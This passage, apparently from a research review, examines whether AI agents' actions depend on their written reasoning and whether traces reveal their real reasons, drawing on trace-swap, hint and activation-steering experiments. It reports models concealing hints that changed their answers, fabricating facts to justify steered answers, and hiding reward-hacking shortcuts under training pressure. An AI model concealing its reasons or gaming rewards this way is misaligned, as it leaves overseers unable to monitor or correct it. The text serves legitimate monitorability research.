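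| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, reasoning cut | Area, mistake added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
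| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's dependence on its reasoning falls almost steadily from the hardest questions to the easiest. Reasoning changed more than 60% of its answers on AQuA and fewer than 10% on each of the three science sets. Gains in accuracy follow a different pattern. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

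Replacing the reasoning with dots made accuracy no higher than it was with no reasoning, so the extra tokens alone did not help. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

Dependence also varied with the model. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, dependence fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. A model that can already do a task depends less on its trace, so a result from one model may not hold for its successor.

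### How an actor can bypass the trace

If the actor sees only the trace, everything it learns about the situation has to come through the trace. When the thinker writes the same trace in two different situations, the actor must have the same probabilities for its actions in both. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality:

I(situation; action) ≤ I(situation; h(r))

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality limits what the actor can know, but the actor can still reject the trace's conclusion. It could read the trace's description of the kitchen, ignore the advice and decide for itself, or it could type "look" every turn.

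An actor that sees the observation as well as the trace can choose its action directly from the observation, however sensible the trace is. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, state this formally for driving models. They call a model mechanistically faithful if overwriting a step of its trace changes the action through the later steps alone, with no leftover influence from the observation. Such a model would always produce reasoning consistent with the scene and the action, but a model can also write fully consistent reasoning and still compute its action directly from the observation.

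Training can therefore make a model's actions agree with its traces more often without necessarily making the actions depend more on the traces. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies and used it to reward a driving model. On German roads, 61.4% of the driving model's outputs were consistent at every step, compared with 43.4% after training on path accuracy alone. They did not edit the model's traces to test whether its paths depended on them. They also drew hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model both reasoned and steered appropriately in 7.6% of these scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 4.6%, a difference of about two scenes.

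*CausalDriveBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a bypass. The researchers gave driving models incompatible rationales for the same scene, prescribing emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The models produced nearly identical paths whenever they had the camera images or the car's recent motion.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the observation does not determine the action. They used DeepThinkVLA, a model for controlling a robot arm that writes out its reasoning before each set of ten movements. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark, all take place in the same tabletop scene, so the goal can be identified only from text, not from the image. The researchers replaced object names, changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", for example.

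| Instruction | Trace | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The model's own, written from that instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

Replacing the misleading trace with a correct one raised success by 47.8 percentage points, even though the instruction was still wrong. No other input named the real goal, so the robot's movements must have depended on the trace. Some of the gain may have come from removing the misleading trace, but Trinh and colleagues did not test the wrong instruction with an empty trace, so we can't tell how much. They had predicted that success with the correct trace would be 5 to 15 points below the normal rate, but it was 38 points below. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the robot, or the conflict between the instruction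 and the trace may have hurt its performance.

Trinh and colleagues also corrupted the traces on the benchmark's other three sets of tasks, where the image determines more of what to do. Success fell by 3.2 to 6.2 points on these sets, compared with 19.3 on LIBERO-Goal in the same series of runs. One would expect this pattern if the model bypasses the trace when it can.

Another test of DeepThinkVLA seems to contradict this one. According to *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), the robot succeeded in 89.0% of attempts with correct reasoning, 90.0% with gibberish and 91.0% with none. But its gripper commands differed from those in the original run for 18.6% to 26.7% of the changed traces. The actions evidently varied with the trace, though the differences rarely decided whether the robot succeeded. Games often allow several good moves too, so an evaluator who compares only final scores can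 miss that the actions depend on the trace.

Some designs remove one of the two routes. In *TacitVLA* (2026), the part of the model that produces the actions never reads the reasoning for the current step. Training the model to write reasoning still improved its actions, so an agent can benefit from learning to reason without depending on its current trace. The method in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) instead makes the answer depend more on the reasoning, by having a model answer parts of a question in separate contexts. Corrupting this reasoning changed the final answer more often than corrupting ordinary step-by-step reasoning did.

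### The file-lock experiment

The most detailed test on an agent is in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026). The agent manages four files (three logs and a report), each either locked or unlocked. It has to archive every unlocked log, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It gets one command per turn for at most eight turns.

The game begins by listing which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it was, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can check a file, which uses a turn, or work out the state from the history. For example, if a file started out locked and the job has flipped it once, it is now unlocked. The full history of commands and events stays in the prompt, so a program that replays it can recover the state of every lock.

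Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with native reasoning on and off. The violation rate is the share of move or delete attempts that targeted a locked file, counting only files still in the logs folder.

| Reasoning now | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Commands only | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands and short replies | 2.3% | 3.7% |
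| Yes | Everything, including reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Reasoning before each command lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the earlier reasoning as well lowered it by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in 44% of games without reasoning and in 74% to 76% with it, so the agents did not avoid violations by doing less.

Keeping earlier reasoning helped more in longer games. With sixteen turns and seven lock changes, it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also helped agents that did not reason at the current turn. On 400 saved decisions, it cut Qwen3.5-9B's violations from 39 to 5, partly because the agent moved fewer files overall.

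Old notes can also mislead an agent. The researchers found 75 decisions at which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then announced a change that locked the file. When the agent did not reason again, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its earlier replies in the prompt and in 10 without them. When it did reason again, with the earlier replies in the prompt, it still moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the same file had changed at least once before, and the agent wrongly concluded that it was unlocked. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence cut these errors from 26 to 13, which suggests that the agent had been mixing up the announcements.

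### Replacing the agent's reasoning

These comparisons show that reasoning helps, but the benefit could come from the extra computation an agent does before it acts rather than from the content of the reasoning. To test whether the content matters, Mouseli and Moayedi saved games at 400 points, all on the third turn or later, and varied the text before the next command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, violations per attempt | Qwen3.5-9B, violations per attempt |
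| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.8% (21 of 43) | 40.4% (21 of 52) |
| Dots, as long as the model's own trace | 46.6% (27 of 58) | 39.6% (21 of 53) |
| A trace from a different game | 82.1% (23 of 28) | 40.0% (10 of 25) |
| An accurate table of the locks | 31.7% (32 of 101) | 15.6% (20 of 128) |
| The model's own trace | 5.8% (3 of 52) | 4.3% (2 of 46) |

The rates without a trace are higher than in the full games, but the two are not directly comparable because the saved points leave out the early turns, and here the model always chose its most probable command. The relevant comparison is between rows, where only the model's own reasoning about its own game prevented most violations.

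The table of locks gave the actor every fact it would otherwise have had to work out, but surprisingly, Qwen3-8B still aimed nearly a third of its attempts at locked files. With the table, it checked files 18 times instead of 155, issued 148 move commands instead of 79, and made more violations in total than with no text at all. Having this information was evidently not enough for it to choose a safe command.

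### Swapping traces between histories

Mouseli and Moayedi then created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. The model wrote a trace for each version, and the researchers swapped the traces before the model chose a command. The table shows the number of pairs in which the model moved the file in the version where the file was locked.

| Lock during the game | Model | No trace | Own trace | Trace from the unlocked version |
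| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never changed | Qwen3-8B | 4 of 114 | 0 of 114 | 43 of 114 |
| Never changed | Qwen3.5-9B | 9 of 104 | 0 of 104 | 41 of 104 |
| Changed once | Qwen3-8B | 17 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 39 of 122 |
| Changed once | Qwen3.5-9B | 98 of 303 | 7 of 303 | 12 of 303 |

The actor, Qwen3-8B, followed the trace almost completely, even when the history in its own context contradicted it. With the changed histories, it moved the file in only 43 of 114 pairs, but many of the traces recommended something else, such as checking a file or moving a different one. With the histories they came from, the same traces led it to move the file in 45 pairs. Changing the history under a fixed trace therefore changed that outcome in at most two pairs.

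Qwen3.5-9B is the exception after a lock change, with only 12 such moves in 303 pairs. Removing the trace raised the number of bad moves from 7 to 98, so the model wasn't ignoring it. But with its own reasoning, the model moved the file in only 12 pairs even when the file was unlocked and safe to move. Swapping two traces can reveal dependence only if they would lead to different actions, and here both led to almost the same behavior.

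In another test, the researchers edited only the explicit statements about a file's lock, such as changing "beta.log is locked" to "beta.log is unlocked". This made the agent somewhat more likely to move the file in the locked version, with about a quarter of the effect of a full swap, but it changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. In one edited trace, Qwen3.5-9B's notes listed alpha.log as "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left it alone.

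The actor therefore seems to follow the conclusion or plan in the trace without checking it against the facts stated earlier. Closed actors in the exam experiments behaved similarly when they copied a leaked answer. If an evaluator edits a supporting fact, the action may not change even when the actor depends heavily on the trace. Making the same edit while the thinker was still reasoning might have changed the conclusion.

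Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, found that moves in a board game also depend on only part of the trace. They ran a tournament of four-in-a-row on a small grid among 27 models and analyzed the 14 whose complete traces they could read. They used GPT-5 to extract from each trace the moves and replies that the model had considered. A formula that scored only the positions one move ahead predicted the models' choices better than one that used their whole lookahead. On turns where only one formula predicted the choice correctly, the one-move formula was right 1,236 times and the whole-lookahead formula 512 times. Deleting selected paragraphs from the traces likewise suggested that the choice depended mainly on the shallow parts. A trace from this game can therefore contain careful lookahead, several moves deep, that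 had little influence on the model's choice.

### Answers that survive altered reasoning

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports much weaker dependence. An agent based on GPT-4o answered questions step by step. A program then reversed the logic of the first step, and the agent wrote the rest again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed largely the same in 92% of cases on general knowledge, 96% on science and 20% on mathematics. In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost the same answer as before.

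Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning is often "Reasoning Theater" and that the answers come from what the model already knows. The experiment can't establish this, because the agent wrote every step after the altered one itself. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction and returned to its usual view. An agent that writes "that premise is wrong" and then answers correctly may well be depending on its trace. The result shows that changing an early step is a poor way to control the answer when the model knows the subject.

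The sample is also unclear. The paper describes 500 questions but reports an overall survival rate of 76.7% from 30 traces. The rates of 92%, 96% and 20% for the separate categories can't all come from those 30 traces, because they would require at least 40. The gap between mathematics and the other subjects is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates are not reliable.

### Does the type of task explain the difference?

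One explanation for the conflict is that a model can recall a well-known fact without its trace, but needs the trace to work out a changing state or a sum. The results within single studies fit this. GPT-4o's answers were far more sensitive to the trace in mathematics than in science. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, dependence was lowest on questions the model could already answer, and fell as addition problems got easier. The robot arm was most sensitive to its trace where the image didn't determine the goal.

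But the methods also differ. Khanzadeh changed one early step and allowed corrections, while Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the whole trace and allowed none. Replacing the whole trace should find more dependence on the trace, whatever the task. This difference in method can't explain the gap between subjects within Project Ariadne, where every question got the same treatment, although a model may spot errors about familiar facts more easily.

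The file-lock experiment allows a more direct check, because some locks changed and others did not. Swapped traces had more effect when the lock never changed, even though the actor could then read its value in the history. The reverse would be expected if the actor depended on the trace because it had to work out the lock's state. In a matched set of pairs, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file after a swap in 59 of 122 cases without a lock change and 39 of 122 with one. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 155 of 303 cases without a change and 12 of 303 with one. The models' own traces recommended the move more often when the lock had never changed, so swaps could transfer that recommendation more often.

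The violations without reasoning support the same conclusion. When Qwen3-8B acted directly, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file that the history had described as locked, with no change since. In those cases, the model failed to connect a fact already written in the history to the rule about what it could move. That would also explain why the table of locks helped so little.

A better explanation is that the actor depends heavily on the trace when it has no good action ready without it. For a general-knowledge question, the remembered fact is itself the answer. A driving model can get a plausible path from the images and the car's recent motion. In the file task, a lock is only one input to a plan, and without reasoning Qwen3-8B rarely found the useful move even when the lock never changed. It moved the unlocked file in 18 of 114 pairs, compared with 45 after reasoning.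 This explanation also fits the differences between models on the same questions, which the type of task alone can't explain.

Swapping the trace has limits as a test, because an actor may follow a bad trace that it did not need. Qwen3-8B moved a locked file in 4 of 114 pairs with no trace, but in 43 with a misleading one. The robot arm likewise lost about 20 points when its trace was corrupted, even though its instruction was correct. Evaluators should run both tests, deleting the trace to see whether the actor needs it and swapping it to see whether the actor will follow it against other evidence.

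Most of these experiments put the altered text where the model's own reasoning normally goes, and none used a different model as the actor. An actor that reads the trace in its prompt may treat it more like advice. A two-stage protocol makes this easy to test, even with a closed model, because the scaffold builds the action query and can insert any trace. In the mug game, the evaluator could save one history in which the agent holds the plate and another in which its hands are empty, collect a trace for each, and run the actor several times on each of the four pairings of history and trace. If the actor tries to take the mug whenever the trace recommends it, even when the agent is holding the plate, it is following the trace.

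## Whether the trace states the real reasons

Even when the actor follows a trace exactly, the trace can give the evaluator a false account of why the agent acted. In an invented variation on the mug game, a bug in the scaffold adds a line from a test file to the observation: "expected: put plate on table". With the line present, the thinker writes that it may be able to carry only one thing and should put the plate down. Without it, the thinker attributes the problem to the spelling and tries the mug again. The leaked line therefore determined the conclusion, but the trace contains no mention of it.

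The actor returns "put plate on table". If the evaluator swaps in a different trace, the action changes, so trace dependence is high. Disclosure is low because the trace omits the consideration that decided the action. An evaluator who trusts the log will credit the agent with working out the one-object rule and expect it to do so again after someone fixes the bug.

To test whether the trace states the real reasons for a conclusion, the evaluator has to change a detail in the thinker's context x, see whether the conclusion changes, and, if it does, check whether the trace mentions that detail. Swapping traces can't reveal whether the real reasons are missing.

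Many papers use the word "faithful" for either property, and some use it for a third. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a step in an agent's reasoning faithful if the evidence available at that point supports it. In the paper's example, an agent names the right series of books after assuming, without checking, that a phrase in the question pointed to one of them. That trace may accurately disclose the agent's reasoning, even though the reasoning is poor. In the mug game with the leaked line, the written reasoning is sensible but omits the real reason.

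### Why a second query doesn't help

The thinker reaches its conclusion before the scaffold sends the action query. An actor that sees only the trace can't recover a reason that the thinker left out of it. If the evaluator asked the actor to explain its choice, the best answer it could give would be that it had followed the trace.

An actor that also sees the observation may choose an action partly for reasons that aren't in the trace. The trace in the example recommends putting the plate down but doesn't say where. The actor might have picked the table over the counter because of the leaked line, which is also in its context. It returns only a short command, so the log contains no reason for choosing the table. A scaffold can reduce this problem by requiring the thinker to state the complete command. Removing the observation from the action query would reduce it further, but the actor might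 then get an object's name wrong.

### Planting a hint

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the best-known test of whether models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers added a biasing feature to multiple-choice prompts, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and compared the models' answers with their answers to neutral prompts. On 13 reasoning tasks, the bias lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The models justified their new answers with ordinary-looking arguments. The researchers reviewed 426 of these explanations and found one that mentioned the bias.

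Both models reasoned only because the prompt asked them to, and developers had trained them to write replies that people like. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that training pushes this kind of reasoning to look good, as it does any other reply. Native reasoning might state the real reasons more often, since training usually rewards the final answer and not the text before it.

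In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether a model's trace acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. In some prompts the hint was a remark that a professor favored that answer, and in others it was in the question's metadata or in what looked like grading code. The researchers kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and checked whether the trace acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For many kinds of hint, the rate was below 20%. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) and other later papers cite the 25–39% range.

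A model sometimes changes its answer by chance, so the rate at which traces disclose a hint needs a correction. Suppose 40 answers out of 100 switch to the hinted option, but 4 would have switched on a rerun even without the hint. If 9 traces acknowledge the hint, the raw disclosure rate is 9/40, or 22.5%, and the corrected rate is 9/36, or 25%. Chen, Benton and colleagues made a similar correction.

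*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) presents further evidence of systematic underreporting. It also describes earlier cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while using one to answer it. Asking a model afterward why it acted is therefore a poor substitute for the experiment. The rates of 25% and 39% were measured on two models from early 2025, so an evaluator who wants a figure for a current model has to repeat the test. With a closed model, the evaluator may see only the provider's summary. If the hint is missing from the summary, either the thinker or the model that wrote the summary could have left it out.

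*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a serious objection to reading these rates as a measure of false reasoning. It argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint toward option C might lead a model to examine C first and find a sound argument for it. The model's answer then rests on that argument, which is in the trace, and the hint explains only why the model examined C first. Such a trace is incomplete, but it contains no invented reasoning.

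The objection is stronger for some purposes than for others. The argument for C may be a good explanation of which text led to the answer. But the trace is misleading if an evaluator wants to predict what the agent will do without the hint, since the model would have answered differently. Evaluators usually want the prediction, because they run an agent in a test environment to learn how it will behave elsewhere.

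The test also measures disclosure only on questions where a hint changed the answer, and the model was presumably unsure about those. The disclosure rate across all of an agent's turns could be higher or lower. And an experimenter can remove only what is in the prompt, so editing it won't erase a move in *Zork* that the thinker remembers from training. An evaluator could instead change the game's map so that the remembered move fails, and see whether the agent still tries it.

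### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

If a model settles on an answer before it writes anything, the reasoning it then writes can't be how it reached that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such answers in the activations of five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters). The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism, a conclusion follows from its premises, a social act is acceptable, or a sentence about sports is plausible.

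Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, before the model had written a word, and then let it reason and answer. From 500 training questions they computed the average activation before a "yes" and before a "no", and took the difference:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations align with w. The researchers scored it by AUC, the probability that a random question the model goes on to answer "yes" gets a higher value than a random question it answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The five-model averages below are calculated from their results for each model.

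| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | AUC before reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social judgments | −0.2 | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | +1.2 | 0.996 |
| Sports | +9.4 | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 | 0.748 |

On the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped on average, the final answer was almost fully predictable in advance. Cox and colleagues conclude that on logical deduction the models work out more of the answer while they write. That is plausible, but reasoning helped nearly as much on sports questions, where the answers were much easier to predict. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning but had the lowest AUC (0.688). Its accuracy was only 62%, so some of its answers may have been hard to predict because they were close to guesses.

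Reasoning can be useful even when the answer is predictable. On anachronisms, Qwen 2.5 7B's probe reached an AUC of 1.000, yet the model scored 87.0% with reasoning and 75.2% when told to answer directly. AUC measures only whether the "yes" cases rank above the "no" cases, so a model could rank them correctly internally and still say "yes" too often when it has to answer at once. The reasoning may have helped the model use information it already had.

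Cox and colleagues then tried to change the answers. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of w to the activations x:

x̃ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". The control was a random vector of the same length as w and at right angles to it. Pushing along w flipped more answers than the control did in every combination of model and task, usually by a wide margin. The control also flipped many answers, leveling off at around half in the smaller models, roughly the rate expected if the push had reduced them to guessing.

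When the push toward "yes" flipped the model's answer, the model sometimes made up a fact to justify the new one. In one case it had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible, but after the push it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the opposite answer. In other cases the premises stayed true, but the conclusion didn't follow from them. A trace with fabricated premises can still look coherent, so an evaluator who checks only whether the steps fit together will miss the fabrication.

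The experiment does not show whether the models had decided before they reasoned. The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its answer, which may have partly biased its choice of the final word. They acknowledge this and say that stopping the steering just before the answer would help separate this bias from any effect on an earlier decision. Their vector also seems to represent general ideas such as "impossible", from which one can infer the answer, rather than an explicit record of a choice.

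A decodable answer can also be revised. Replacing the reasoning with "..." changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms, one of the most predictable tasks. As in the file-lock experiment, the models followed text they didn't need to reach an answer.

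*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. It also cites differing results on how early answers can be decoded. Boppana and colleagues (2026) could decode answers to easy MMLU questions early in the reasoning, while another team, also led by a Xu, found that precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the reasoning ended.

Native reasoning may also behave differently. Cox and colleagues tested one model trained to reason and had some success predicting its answers but little changing them. They suspect that such models still reason after the fact when they are confident, because deriving a known answer again wastes computation. Their experiments don't establish how often this happens.

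In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B judge whether requests to a music assistant were safe, and inserted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning. They measured how closely each later step aligned with a direction in the model's activations that separates safe from unsafe prompts. The inserted step caused a small shift that soon faded in cases they labeled easy, but the shift lasted for many steps in hard cases. This difference is partly due to the labels, since a case counted as hard only if a flawed step could change the model's output. The lasting shift still suggests that the model used the altered text in its later reasoning, rather than only switching its answer at the end.

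### Work that has to pass through the text

We have more reason to trust a trace when the task is difficult. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can't return to an early one within the same pass, so the model has to write a token and read it back on the next pass. Korbak and colleagues infer that any sufficiently long chain of steps, each depending on the result of the one before, must go through the written reasoning at some point.

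A model may think out loud because the task requires it (necessity) or because it tends to (propensity). It may write out easy reasoning from habit, and later training could remove that habit. When a task is too long for one pass, the model has to write out its reasoning to complete it.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the argument quantitative by defining opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can read. Each simple operation counts as one step, and operations that don't depend on each other run in parallel. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add the numbers in pairs and one to add the two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one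 output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, they calculated that

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the context. With 1,024 tokens the limit is 11,522 steps, and with 131,072 tokens it is 11,662. Reading 128 times as much text adds only 140 steps. Writing text adds far more, because each new token starts another pass. A trace of 1,000 tokens allows a chain of up to about 11.5 million steps, with a readable token after every pass.

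These figures are upper limits, and the true depth could be much lower, but they allow for a lot of reasoning that never appears in the trace. An agent can surely work out that it must put down a plate in far fewer than 11,000 steps. Copying an answer from a leaked line takes even fewer, so the serial argument and the hint experiments are compatible. A hint can also let a model skip the long derivation that a hard question would otherwise require, which may explain why Chen, Benton and colleagues found less disclosure on the harder of their two question sets.

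The argument is more useful for long planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that, on widely held assumptions, low-depth circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently. Planning in a general model of sequential decisions is one of these problems. If an agent finds a good plan that needs many dependent steps, and neither the environment nor its memory supplies that plan, the agent must do some of the work in the trace.

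Even if a thinker has to write down some of its work, the trace may omit reasons an evaluator wants to see. In a longer version of the file-lock game, a thinker might have to write down each lock change to keep track of the files. It could still leave out its preference for archiving one log before another, since that needs no calculation. Korbak and colleagues warn that relevant reasoning can be missing even on hard tasks. They also note that a model's need to write its reasoning down doesn't ensure that people can understand it. For that they rely on the habits of ordinary language that models learn from human text.

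A different architecture could weaken the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the limit grows in proportion to the length of the text in a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from one token to the next, but only with the logarithm of that length in a transformer. If a model feeds its internal states back to itself instead of words, and people can't interpret those states, the whole reasoning stage may count as one opaque computation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a related measure to track such changes.

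This became a practical question in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra would also make it reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company is committed to keeping the written reasoning interpretable, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026). *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as saying that if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". An evaluator who relies on the serial argument needs to know the thinker's architecture, which is often secret for closed models.

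### How training changes disclosure

Training can also change what a model mentions without changing its architecture. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's estimate of this effect from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The analysis covered shortcuts, in which a model scores highly without doing the task as intended.

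Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. When Google hid the reasoning from the training process in a comparable run, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

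The number of shortcuts that the model disclosed fell by much less than 61%. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a period at the start and 126 in an equally long period at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The number it didn't mention would have grown from about 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80, or by 10%. The model still disclosed most of its shortcuts, apparently with fewer of the telltale words. An evaluator who counted only those words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it was growing.

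The change also affects how much an evaluator can infer from silence. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut on 20% of tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. The chance that it took a shortcut, given a trace that doesn't mention any, is

0.20 × s / (0.20 × s + 0.80)

where s is the share of shortcuts it leaves unmentioned. With s = 11.2% the chance is 2.7%, and with s = 36.4% it is 8.3%. A clean trace from the later model leaves about three times as much doubt, though the two traces might look alike.

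Training can have this effect without directly pressuring the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that in toy environments, penalizing a property of a model's output also removed that property from its reasoning, even when the property was relevant to the task. Korbak and colleagues had suggested that a habit learned in one text carries over to the other because the same weights usually produce both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause, rewards that don't match what the developer wanted.

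A two-stage protocol might help the trace disclose the real reasons if the thinker and the actor are separate models, because a developer can then train the actor on how its actions look to a grader without updating the thinker. The benefit would depend on keeping the thinker out of that training. Splitting the turn into two stages after training can't restore what the thinker has already learned to leave out, so each new version of the thinker needs its own hint test, even if its scores and the style of its traces haven't changed.
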